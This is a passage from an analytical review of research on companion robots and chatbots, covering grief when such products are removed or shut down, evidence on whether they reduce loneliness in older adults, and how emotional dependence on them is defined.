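| I am satisfied with my relationship with RoBoHoN | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| I feel lonely | 1.77 | 2.77 |

Only the change in loneliness was significant. In interviews after the two months, 12 of the 13 said they had felt lonely without the robot. The loneliness lasted between a day and a week for nine of them and one to two months for two others. One was still lonely when the study ended.

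Most people said their loneliness had passed within a week, yet the group rated itself lonelier two months after the robot was removed than at the time of removal. This may be because the first ratings reflected life with the robot and the later ones life without it. But the researchers had not measured everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived, so they could not tell whether people had become lonelier than they were originally or had returned to their usual level. They also had no comparison group, and an older person's health or social life can change a good deal in two months. Relatives and care staff, who rated the participants' loneliness separately, saw no significant change.

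The interviews may also have overstated the distress. The researchers asked directly whether the robot's absence had made people lonely, and counted any report of loneliness as distress.

Yamazaki and colleagues conclude that participants were still attached to the robot two months after it was removed. Part of their evidence is a questionnaire about close relationships, which they reworded to be about robots, with items such as worrying that robots would abandon you. On a seven-point scale, participants' avoidance of closeness with the robot was 2.96 at removal and 2.53 two months later, not a significant change. Their avoidance of closeness with people was much higher, at 4.29 and 4.26. However, with only 13 participants, the study could have missed a real change, and the questionnaire measures attachment style, not whether the robot gave them security.

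The individual cases are more informative than the averages. An 86-year-old woman still thought of RoBoHoN about seven times a day. A neighbour lent her an animal-shaped thermometer that could say a few words, and she played with a robot dog at her day centre. Both helped, but she preferred RoBoHoN because it could talk. That is a preference for a kind of robot, so she might have been just as happy with a different RoBoHoN.

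The woman in the nursing home reacted most strongly. She had screamed every day before the robot came, and staff only realised how much it had calmed her when she got worse after it was taken away, especially at night. In Khan and Blagrove's terms, the robot seems to have regulated her emotional state, although nobody tested whether another robot or a patient listener would have calmed her equally well. However, staff said she became more aggressive towards certain residents while she had it. Her caregiver opposed bringing it back if she would later have to lose it again.

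At the other extreme, three of the 13 participants said after two months that RoBoHoN was nothing special or just a robot. Others called it a brother, a friend, a grandchild or someone waiting at home. None regretted having had it.

The study left out three people because they bought a new RoBoHoN when the researchers collected the first one. This probably made the reported distress milder, since people who pay for a replacement are likely to be among those who would have missed the robot most. Their purchases also suggest that a different unit of the same model was good enough for them. But if they could not buy the original, we cannot tell whether they would have preferred it.

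### When the maker stops supporting the robot

Sony stopped repairing the original Aibo robot dogs in 2014, eight years after it stopped making them. Owners turned to independent repairers, who took spare parts from donated Aibos, and some owners held Buddhist funerals for their dogs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats these funerals as evidence that people can suffer real harm when a company drops a companion product.

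Owners may hold a funeral for a robot without mourning it as they would a pet. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen interviewed a family of Japanese heritage who connected the Aibo funerals with a custom of showing respect to objects. The repairs are better evidence of a bond, because owners went to trouble and expense for one ageing machine. But some people reportedly wanted to transfer their Aibo's "soul" to a new unit, so the original body was not essential to everyone.

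Jibo was a talking home robot that grew out of Cynthia Breazeal's research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2019, after another company had acquired its maker, owners learned that its servers would close and that it would lose most of its abilities. Some heard this from the robot itself. Taipei Times (2019) describes a family whose Jibo danced and played word games with the children but also interrupted their mother's conference calls. She and her husband had been thinking of moving it to a spare bedroom. She said her heart broke when she heard that it would shut down, and she compared Jibo to a husband's annoying dog that you discover you loved all along.

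Another owner, Kenneth Williams, was mainly disappointed by the same closure. He told The Verge that he had not cried, but that people expect the products they buy to last. The mother's reaction shows that people can miss a robot they had grown tired of. People may value something more when they are about to lose it, so what they say in the week of a shutdown may not reflect how they felt before.

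Moxie's owners had very little warning. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round. The robot cost $799 and had been on sale for four years. It used an online language model to hold conversations, so it could not work without the company's servers.

Embodied told Moxie owners in its *Closing FAQs* that the service would probably end within days and that nobody would be able to run the robot locally. The company could not offer refunds, but if someone bought it or its assets, it would try to prioritize people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some of them as a holiday present. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lenders. According to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, some would probably have to pay off the full loan for a robot that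 no longer worked.

Embodied also provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children, written as if from the "Global Robotics Lab", the robot character's fictional home. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) analysed the company's public messages and users' online reactions, and found that Embodied had missed chances to prepare families for their last conversations with the robot. Parents had to comfort their children, explain what was happening and deal with the technical problems themselves.

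Some parents posted videos of crying children saying goodbye, while other customers angrily demanded refunds. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes an adult owner who asked her Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. The robot said it liked the idea, and when she said "I love you", it replied that it loved her too. According to Embodied's chief executive, some parents offered to pay subscription fees far above anything the company had considered, and others suggested buying the company. Such offers suggest that these parents cared about more than the money they had lost. But the chief executive was still looking for someone to rescue the company, so had a reason to emphasise how much customers valued the robot.

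The videos show that some children were very upset, but not how many. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Want You to Die*, searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram eight months later. Among 280 results they found 11 different videos about the shutdown, although Moxie had reportedly reached tens of thousands of American families. Other parents may have deleted their videos or kept them private, and parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to film them. The researchers then showed four clips of distressed children to 72 adults, mainly to ask who was responsible, so their survey measured public reactions to the children's distress rather than owners' reactions to losing a robot.

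Yang and colleagues use the term "robotic bereavement" for grief over the involuntary loss of a robot with which someone has formed a significant bond. The term reasonably describes what some of the children seemed to feel. But it applies only if there was already a bond, so calling a child bereaved is not evidence of one.

Embodied had told owners that nobody could run Moxie locally, but it later offered OpenMoxie, software that could keep the robot working after the shutdown without the company's servers. Yang and colleagues criticise the project for arriving at the last minute, requiring technical skill and coming without support. It is unclear how many families managed to use it.

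### Public mourning

News stories about these closures often cite the sad messages people post online. Carter, Reig and colleagues (2020), in *Death of a Robot*, tested how closely such messages resemble mourning for people. They collected tweets about three celebrities, three animals, Notre-Dame cathedral after its 2019 fire, and three robots: Jibo, the home robot Kuri, and NASA's Mars rover Opportunity. After removing names and other identifying details, they asked 354 people in the United States and Canada to guess whether individual tweets were about a human, an animal, a robot or an object.

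People guessed "human" 74% of the time, although only about a third of the tweets concerned humans. The researchers also counted pronouns in a larger set of tweets. These are some of the results:

| Subject of the tweets | Guesses of "human" | "It" as a share of pronouns counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Miller, a musician | 94% | 21% |
| Grumpy Cat | 76% | 11% |
| Opportunity | 63% | 30% |
| Notre-Dame | 54% | 59% |
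| Jibo | 45% | 48% |
| Kuri | 38% | 63% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that people mourn robots in much the same words they use for living things, but reserve some expressions for people and animals. "Rest in peace" appeared in most tweets about dead people and animals, but rarely in those about robots.

The results for individual robots give less support to the idea that the tweets express attachment. Readers mistook tweets about a damaged cathedral for tweets about a human more often than they did tweets about Jibo, so sorrowful language does not require a relationship. Opportunity inspired the most humanlike language of the three robots, yet it was on Mars, and hardly anyone who mourned it can have had contact with it. When people wrote "you" in tweets about Opportunity, they were addressing the rover 73% of the time. For Jibo, a robot built to live with families, the figure was 22%,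 though that is based on only 36 uses of the word.

*How do we feel when a robot dies?* (2019) found a similar public reaction when vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. The tweets it analyzed showed a marked negative response, which the paper interprets as a sign of emotional connection. Most of the people tweeting had probably never met hitchBOT either, so their distress may be closer to the empathy in the mallet experiment, where people hesitated to hit a robot they barely knew, than to an owner's feeling for a robot at home.

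### Losing the machine and losing the character

A robot's body and its character do not always disappear together. The cases differ in what the owner has left:

| Case | The machine | The character |
|---|---|---|
| RoBoHoN trial | The researchers removed it | It went with the machine |
| Aibo after 2014 | It wore out, with no official repairs | It lasted as long as the machine worked |
| Moxie | It stayed in the home | It stopped when the servers closed |
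| Luka, a reading robot | It stayed in the home | It still worked offline |

Zhao and McEwen followed up families four years after their preschool children had begun using Luka, a robot about 24 centimetres tall that reads picture books aloud. By 2025 the children were aged 7 to 10 and no longer needed it, but 18 of the 19 families the researchers reached had kept theirs.

Families gave several reasons for keeping the robot. Twelve described affection for it or treated it as a kind of person, and 11 valued it as a reminder of the child's early years. Fourteen had given it a role in their routines, such as playing music or reading to a younger sibling. One parent said throwing it out would feel wrong because it would be like throwing away a gift, not because anyone thought it was alive. People keep old blankets and baby books for similar reasons, so keeping a robot does not show that anyone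 is attached to it in Ainsworth's sense.

A few children also used the robot they had kept. Ella, who was 8 and afraid of the dark, took Luka to her room to tell a story or play music, which made her feel that someone was there. This resembles using a safe haven, since she sought the robot out when she was frightened. Nobody tested whether another talking toy would have comforted her just as much.

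Only one family gave its robot away, to a young cousin after moving to a smaller flat. The mother thought her daughter had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. Zhao and McEwen take this as a sign that children who do not treat a robot as alive give it up more easily. But this is only one case, and its details may be mixed up, because elsewhere in the paper a mother with the same family number explains why the robot is a valuable memento.

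Luka's families could gradually use the robot less without losing it. Moxie's owners still had the robot's body, but it no longer responded, and the company was still looking for someone to take over the service. Pataranutaporn (2026) uses the concept of ambiguous loss in work on chatbots. Psychologists developed this term for losses without a clear ending, as when a relative goes missing or has advanced dementia. It describes the experience of Moxie's owners well, though nobody has measured whether having the unresponsive robot in the house makes the loss harder or offers some comfort.

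Embodied had promised to delete its customers' data unless a buyer took over. If it deleted the data and a family had no copy, a Moxie revived with OpenMoxie would have its original body and something like its old character, but no record of the child. It would resemble the wiped original in the swap test. Interviews with families who revived a Moxie could show whether children accepted it as the same robot.

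People can also feel loss when a chatbot changes, even though it has no physical body. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, removed erotic role-play. Users kept their accounts and the names they had given their companions, but many complained that the companion had turned cold and was no longer itself. Yang and colleagues cite studies that describe grief among Replika users. Some of the anger was probably about losing a feature that many users had paid for, rather than about attachment.

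A similar case occurred in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users could still read their old conversations, but some missed the older model's warmth and protested. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

In both cases the companion's manner changed although much of its stored history remained, so that history does not seem to be enough to make a companion feel the same. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that an update can feel like a loss if it changes a companion's behaviour enough, and these reactions fit that suggestion. They do not show that users were attached to a unique individual. Millions of people used GPT-4o, and someone who missed it would presumably have been content with any copy that had access to their conversations. Online complaints also come from the users who cared most,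 so they may not reflect how most users felt. A robot with a changed character would still have its familiar body, which might soften the change or make it more unsettling.

### Anger, money, routine or grief

In the RoBoHoN trial, most participants felt lonely after the researchers took the robot away. Neither lost money nor anger at a faulty product can explain this, because the robot was on loan and had not broken down. These explanations are more plausible for adults who had paid $799 for a Moxie, but less so for young children, who had not bought the robot themselves.

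Customers also get angry when companies switch off devices that nobody regards as companions. Popular Science gives the example of Spotify's Car Thing, a gadget for playing music in cars, whose users sued after Spotify announced that the device would stop working. When Amazon ended support for its wheeled robot Astro, it refunded the full price of about $2,350 and added a $300 credit. Comparing owners who got such a refund with owners who did not would show how much of their distress was about money. If refunded owners were still upset weeks later, money could not be the main reason.

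The loss of a routine is harder to rule out. Several of Yamazaki's participants said they stopped missing the robot as housework, day care or health problems took up their attention. We would expect this if they had lost a habit, although people recover from grief in much the same way. The woman who had called RoBoHoN someone waiting at home may have missed the robot itself, or having something there when she came in.

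Routine also makes it hard to interpret someone's refusal to accept another robot. The psychologist Marion Kern told Heise that any break in habit is very stressful for autistic people, so swapping Moxie for a different robot would not help an autistic child. Such a child might reject even another Moxie if it behaved slightly differently. That refusal might have more to do with a need for sameness than with a bond to one particular robot.

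One incident in the Luka study is hard to explain by money or routine. Ethan, aged 9, found that his family had let the robot's battery run out, and cried that it was dead and that they had killed it. He was relieved when it started up again, and the family kept it charged from then on. The robot had been off long enough to lose all its charge, so he can hardly have depended on using it every day. He may have felt guilt as much as grief, and his mother told the story from memory. Still, he was upset by the robot's apparent death rather than by the loss of anything it did for him.

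Of the possible explanations, grief for one particular robot has the least direct evidence. Closing the servers stops every unit of a model at once, so owners have no working equivalent to accept or refuse. Individual breakdowns would be more revealing, as long as the model was still on sale. Researchers could follow owners who accepted a new unit loaded with the old one's data. If these owners soon stopped missing the old robot, they had probably been grieving for a character or a routine. If they kept missing it even though everything else was the same, that would be much stronger evidence of grief for the original robot.

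## Whether companion robots reduce loneliness

The few trials that compare people who receive a robot with similar people who do not suggest that receiving one can make some older people a little less lonely for a few weeks, but it is much less clear that the robot itself is responsible. These trials are a better test than the loneliness that people in the RoBoHoN trial felt after losing the robot, which does not show that having it had made them less lonely.

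### The average effect

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) covers eight randomised trials of robots and similar technology with older people. Only three measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. One tested Paro in weekly group sessions in Taiwan, another tested a humanoid robot in care homes, and the third tested a voice-based system in the United States.

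Across the three trials, people who used the technology ended up less lonely than those who did not, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and dividing by it lets researchers combine results from different questionnaires. On the UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 20 to 80, a standard deviation is about 10 points. Murayama and Takase (2025) took the 10-point figure from an earlier trial of Paro for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. The average effect is therefore about 6.7 points, a little under half the width of the range researchers call moderate loneliness.

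However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 25.7 points less lonely to 12.3 points more lonely, so these three trials cannot rule out a very large benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Gou and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

Other meta-analyses give narrower ranges because they include more studies, though many of these have weaker designs. The table converts each result into UCLA points in the same way:

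| Meta-analysis | Studies of loneliness | Average fall in UCLA points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues | 3 randomised trials | 6.7 | 25.7 lower to 12.3 higher |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 19 studies, 8 with a control group | 5.9 | 9.2 to 2.6 lower |
| *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* | 10 studies, comparing scores before and after | 3.5 | 5.2 to 1.8 lower |
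| *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* | 122 randomised trials of all kinds of help | 5.0 | 6.0 to 3.9 lower |

The last row gives a benchmark from *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), which covers all kinds of programmes for people of all ages and measures their effects up to four weeks after they end. If the averages for robots are right, robots reduce loneliness about as well as other interventions, but those averages come from only a handful of randomised trials, compared with 122 for the benchmark.

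Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) reach the most favourable conclusion in *Wired for companionship*, and call their evidence robust. The 19 studies they reviewed had 1,083 participants, and some tested Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which is not a robot in the sense used here. The eight studies with a control group showed a larger average effect (0.88 standard deviations) than the 11 without one (0.40). Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that rigorous designs are better at detecting the benefit. But the results of the controlled studies varied enormously, and their average effect was only just statistically significant. A few small studies with very large effects could explain the difference equally well. For example, a study of a robotic cat in a Turkish hospital, with 18 patients in each group, reported a far greater benefit than most.

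Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature. They suggest the pattern may be natural, since a companion robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. However, the average effect would still be too high if the missing studies had found no change rather than harm and researchers had not published them.

The results for depression may indicate what will happen as more trials measure loneliness. Across seven trials that measured depression, Gou and colleagues found an average benefit of only 0.25 standard deviations. Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) combined randomised studies of robots with children and adults, and found a non-significant effect on depression of 0.20. It did not examine loneliness, but concluded that the evidence does not yet support using care robots routinely. *Efficacy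 of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, 2026) looked at technology more broadly. Its seven randomised trials, with 580 people, did not show a reliable reduction in loneliness.

Almost all of this evidence is about older machines. Of the 17 studies in *Autonomous conversational agents*, only one used a large language model. Robots that can hold an open-ended conversation might reduce loneliness more, or their users might be more disappointed when the conversation fails.

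### Trials in care homes

In *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*, Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008) compared the robot dog Aibo with a living dog. According to Dawn, they divided 38 residents of three care homes in St Louis into three groups. One had a weekly half-hour visit from Sparky, a trained therapy dog, another had the same visits from Aibo, and the third had no visits. After about two months, both groups that had visits were less lonely than the third. Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008) reports no statistical difference between the robot and the living dog.

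With about 13 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of several points on the loneliness scale, so it does not establish that the two dogs were equally good. It gives stronger evidence that a weekly visit with either dog was better than no visit.

Banks and colleagues also gave residents an adapted questionnaire about attachment to pets. Residents scored high for both dogs, and the Aibo group scored lower only on questions about animal rights and welfare. However, the most attached residents were not the ones whose loneliness fell most, so Banks and colleagues concluded that attachment did not explain the benefit. The trial was small, and the questionnaire measured fondness rather than attachment in Ainsworth's sense, but the result suggests that a robot may not need to form a bond with someone to relieve their loneliness.

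In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) tested Paro, a robot seal, with 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland. Half attended hour-long group sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks, while the other half took part in the home's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly more in the Paro group. Murayama and Takase put the difference between the groups at 7 points on the UCLA scale. This is a stronger comparison than the one in St Louis, because the control group also had something to do. But the sessions brought residents together around an unusual object, so the robot may have helped mainly by giving them something to talk about.

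The trial that best isolates the robot did not measure loneliness. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), 415 people with dementia lived in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. The researchers assigned whole homes, not individuals, to one of three groups, so that residents would not come across another group's robot:

- In nine homes, residents had a working Paro for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks.
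- In ten homes, they had a Paro with its robotic features disabled, which made it a soft toy.
- In nine homes, they had their usual care.

A research assistant handed Paro, a robotic seal, to residents with the same short script each time and then left. In earlier studies of Paro, a person was present to encourage residents, so nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from that person.

Moyle and colleagues filmed the residents and measured their engagement, mood and agitation. Residents looked at the working Paro considerably more than at the disabled one, and talked to it slightly more. Compared with usual care, the working Paro also slightly increased signs of pleasure and reduced agitation on film. But it was not significantly better than the toy for mood or agitation, and a staff questionnaire showed no difference in agitation between the groups. Moyle and colleagues concluded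 that a soft toy may be good enough where money is short.

The trial does not settle whether Paro relieves loneliness, though it has sometimes hurt the robot's reputation. Someone can look calm and still feel lonely, and many people with advanced dementia could not reliably answer a questionnaire about loneliness. Fifteen minutes alone with a robot is also very different from Robinson's group sessions. The trial does show that researchers need a switched-off robot for comparison, since residents may respond to having something soft to hold.

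Not every care-home trial found a benefit. In 2022, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the humanoid robot Pepper with 33 residents for two weeks. Murayama and Takase report that the robot made no significant difference to their loneliness.

### Robots at home

Companies market companion robots mostly to people who live at home, but fewer good trials have taken place there. In one of the best, which ran in and around Tokyo between 2023 and 2024, Murayama and Takase recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone. They randomly chose about half to receive a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. The others received nothing until the trial was over.

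The 68 people who finished the trial had an average age of 82, and nearly all were women. On the UCLA scale, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the control group, a difference of 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). When Murayama and Takase planned the trial, they treated a difference of 7 points as meaningful, so even the upper end of the interval falls short of their standard.

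Trained staff, working in shifts around the clock, received participants' voice messages and wrote sympathetic replies for the robot to speak. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The average participant had five or six exchanges a day. The trial therefore shows that lonely people can benefit from regular messages written by other people and spoken by a robot. It did not test whether a robot that relies on software could do as well.

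Other recent studies are smaller or lack a comparison group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a study of care robots with 60 people in South Korea and a pilot study of Lovot with 15 people. The pilot had no control group, so any improvement might have happened without the robot. Murayama and Takase calculated that a trial needs about 70 people to reliably detect a 7-point difference. Detecting a 3-point difference would require several times as many. The review also covers data on the Hyodol doll, which showed no significant change. Bang Chun-ja's affection for her doll may be real even if such dolls do little for the average user's loneliness score.

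Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, gave an inexpensive robotic pet to 19 people in independent and assisted living and surveyed them three times over six months. People liked the pet throughout. Their loneliness did not fall, but it was already low at the start, which left little room for improvement. Rebola and Malle suggest that the pet helped maintain people's well-being. The study had no comparison group, though, so it is just as possible that their well-being would have stayed the same anyway.

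In the five-week experiment by Laban and colleagues, participants talked online with Pepper ten times and reported feeling less lonely as the sessions went on. They all talked to the robot, however, so the study cannot separate Pepper's effect from that of talking about oneself each week.

New York State's Office for the Aging gives the desktop robot ElliQ to older residents, and in 2023 it announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. The agency runs the programme with the robot's maker, so this is not an independent evaluation. The figure also cannot describe a fall in scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which range from 20 to 80, because the largest possible drop is 75%. It more plausibly refers to the share of users who said that ElliQ helped, which would measure satisfaction rather than loneliness.

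### Why loneliness might fall

Loneliness could fall after a robot arrives for at least four reasons: the robot itself, attention from staff or researchers, novelty, and conversation that the robot prompts between people. The cause matters for how a care home uses the robot. If most of the benefit comes from the person who brings it, leaving residents alone with the robot to save staff time would remove most of that benefit.

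Banks and colleagues tried to limit the effect of human attention by keeping the researcher who delivered the dogs from interacting with the residents. But someone still came to see these residents every week, while nobody came to see the control group. A fairer comparison would give the control group a visitor who brought a plant or a magazine. In Tokyo, the robot group had contact with the staff who answered their messages and with a technician who came to install the robot and teach them to use it.

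The evidence conflicts on whether the benefit depends on conversation between people. In Auckland, Paro drew more residents into discussion than the home's own dog did, and residents talked to it and touched it more. This fits the idea that the seal relieved loneliness by making the home more sociable. But in an earlier study of living dogs, Banks and Banks (2005) found that individual visits reduced loneliness more than group visits, and concluded that socialising was not the main cause. The two findings could both be right if loneliness can be relieved in more than one way. A dog may comfort someone who has it to themselves, while a robot seal in a shared lounge may help by giving strangers something to talk about. Neither study can show whether a robot would work better with one resident or with a group, because Banks and Banks used no robots and Robinson's team offered only group sessions.

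Novelty probably accounts for some of the early benefit. In the Queensland trial, residents showed more pleasure with the working Paro than with the toy in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the fifth. By the tenth week, a session with Paro raised visible pleasure less than half as much as it had in the first, but residents continued to look at the working robot more than at the toy. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was little sign of a lasting effect.

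Baisch and Kolling (2026), in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, found signs of a similar decline at home. Longer use of the robot was associated with lower acceptance of it, especially among lonely people, the group such robots are meant to help. Baisch and Kolling suggest that interacting with the robot may have made people more aware of their loneliness. The lonelier participants may also have hoped for more and been more disappointed.

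Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no relationship between how long a study lasted and how much loneliness fell. This is only weak evidence against a novelty effect, because none of the studies with a reported duration lasted longer than 12 weeks. They would have missed a robot that worked well for three months and then went unused.

One trial could separate most of these explanations by randomly assigning lonely people to a working robot, the same robot switched off, regular visits from a person without a robot, or nothing. It would last at least six months and record how often participants saw or spoke to other people. If the working robot did no better than the visits, providers would have to compare the costs of robots and visitors.

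### Replacing human contact or prompting it

Critics worry that people will use companion robots in place of human company, or that relatives and care homes will. Supporters reply that robots can bring people together. The same robot could have either effect, depending on where it is. Paro can be something for residents to share when it is in a lounge, but in a private room it may lead a busy relative to feel that a visit can wait.

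Researchers have rarely measured whether companion robots more often lead people to seek human contact or to mind its absence less. None of the 17 studies in *Autonomous conversational agents* used a validated measure of social isolation, meaning how little contact someone has with other people. A loneliness score cannot distinguish the two effects, since someone might feel less lonely because the robot has encouraged them to phone their sister or because they no longer mind that she never calls.

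The Tokyo trial is an exception, because Murayama and Takase asked participants how often they met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives. The robot did not significantly increase or decrease this contact. Some participants wrote that it had encouraged them to communicate with other people, and a few may well have done so without changing the average. Four weeks is also a short time to gain or lose a friend, and participants lived alone and were already lonely, so they may not have had much contact to lose.

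Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found larger reductions in loneliness in care homes and other institutions than among people in their own homes. They suggest that residents have fewer chances for social contact, so a robot meets an otherwise unmet need. But robots in institutions often come with group sessions and staff who encourage people to join in, which could also explain the difference.

Research on chatbots offers more evidence about whether artificial companions replace human contact, but it is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, partly because it went with less human interaction. This could mean that chatbots replace human contact, or that people who were already withdrawing from others turned to chatbots.

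Experiments can separate these possibilities better because the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom held personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot users tended to think the conversations had gone better than they would have with a person, yet ended up lonelier. In a smaller experiment, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. This experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also gave both groups a daily task on a screen, whereas the French comparison group could spend that time as they liked.

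### How loneliness and use can drive each other

A survey might find that people who talk to machines for company are lonelier than people who do not. The machines may have made them lonely, they may have turned to the machines because they were already lonely, or both. A single survey cannot distinguish these possibilities, but repeated surveys of the same people can show which change tends to come first.

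*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked people's social use of chatbots and their feelings of emotional isolation over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one of four surveys, given four months apart. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice about their lives, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

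People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. These results suggest that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn think easy conversations with a chatbot may crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

The evidence that chatbot use leads to isolation is weaker than the evidence that isolation leads to chatbot use. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The broader measure may change too slowly to show an effect within four months, or the result for the single question may be due to chance. Only 979 people completed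 all four surveys. Some other change could also have led people to chatbots and then made them more isolated, although Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as moving house or a break-up. They describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

Lonely people may seek out robots in the same way. Owners would then tend to be lonelier than non-owners even if the robots were helping them, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Local governments add to this problem when they give robots such as Hyodol to the people who seem most isolated. Random assignment avoids the problem, so a small trial like the one in Tokyo can be better evidence of a robot's effect than a large survey of owners.

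It is harder to say whether robot use would also increase loneliness. Folk and Dunn's participants were 40 years old on average, and many of them could presumably have called a friend instead of opening an app. An 85-year-old who cannot easily leave the house may not have that choice, so a robot would displace less human contact. Visitors can also see a robot, ask about it and play with it, whereas chatbot use is usually private. But a robot that greets its owner at the door and prompts them to interact all day could take up more of their time than an app. The longest study in *Autonomous conversational agents* lasted only four months, the same as the gap between two of Folk and Dunn's surveys.

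## When reliance on a robot becomes dependence

A person is emotionally dependent on a robot when they rely on it for comfort, cannot easily reduce that reliance, and it harms them or crowds out other sources of support. An owner can spend hours a day with a robot without harming anyone, miss it a little when it is away for repair, and otherwise live much as before. Researchers have begun to measure emotional dependence in people who use chatbots, but have hardly done so in people who own robots.

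### Frequent use, reliance, dependence and addiction

Four terms describe different kinds of involvement with a robot, and each needs its own evidence:

| Term | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | The person spends a lot of time with the robot | A record of hours or days |
| Reliance | The person counts on the robot for comfort | Turning to it when upset and feeling better afterwards |
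| Emotional dependence | The person cannot readily cut back, and the reliance harms them or replaces other support | Failed attempts to cut back, along with lost friends, lost sleep or lasting distress |
| Behavioural addiction | The person has lost control of the habit, puts it before other priorities and continues despite serious harm | All three signs, over a long period |

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, gives the same three signs for problematic use of AI and treats any one of them as enough. A diagnosis of gaming disorder, one of the few behavioural addictions that the World Health Organization recognises, requires all three, and the pattern must seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year. There is no equivalent diagnosis for the use of robots or chatbots. Dolan also cites a 2017 paper in the journal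 *Addiction* that argued for strict criteria, so that researchers do not mistake ordinary habits for disorders.

Studies of AI often use "dependence" interchangeably with terms such as "addiction" and "overreliance". In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Twenty were presented as studies of dependence, but many of those defined it as addiction, compulsive use or overreliance. One 2025 paper called AI dependency a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year described dependence as generally less severe than addiction. A student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who cannot get through an evening without his robot could both count as "dependent", although their problems have little in common.

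Some questionnaires also set a very low threshold for dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. A label that applies to three-quarters of users is little help in identifying those who have a problem.

Distress when the robot is unavailable is an especially ambiguous sign of dependence. Ainsworth counted distress at separation as part of any close bond, but addiction researchers may interpret the same reaction as withdrawal. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger of Replika users who lost access to erotic role-play to withdrawal, but acknowledges that this reaction may not amount to a clinical condition. People also grieve when a friend moves away, so distress is evidence of dependence only if the person also cannot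 cut back on using the robot and is worse off as a result.

### Three owners

A widow might greet her robot every morning and tell it her plans. Su, Chen and Karjalainen (2026), in *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, interviewed a woman in China whose mother, who has severe cognitive impairment, similarly greets her robot each morning and confides in it. The widow's daily greeting shows frequent use, and perhaps reliance if she feels calmer afterwards, but not dependence. Her response when her son invites her to stay for a week would be more informative. If she misses the robot for a night or two and then enjoys the visit, she can do without it. If she turns down the invitation because she cannot bear to leave the robot, her reliance has started to deprive her of time with her son.

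If a man who used to meet his friends twice a week now stays at home with his robot, the robot may have displaced his friends. Or he may have stopped going out first, because of depression, poor hearing or a quarrel, and bought the robot to fill his evenings. A single survey cannot show which came first. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* describes a survey of 496 Replika users in China in which dependence statistically explained part of the link between emotional involvement with the chatbot and difficulty communicating with people. The users may have had this difficulty before they started using the chatbot.

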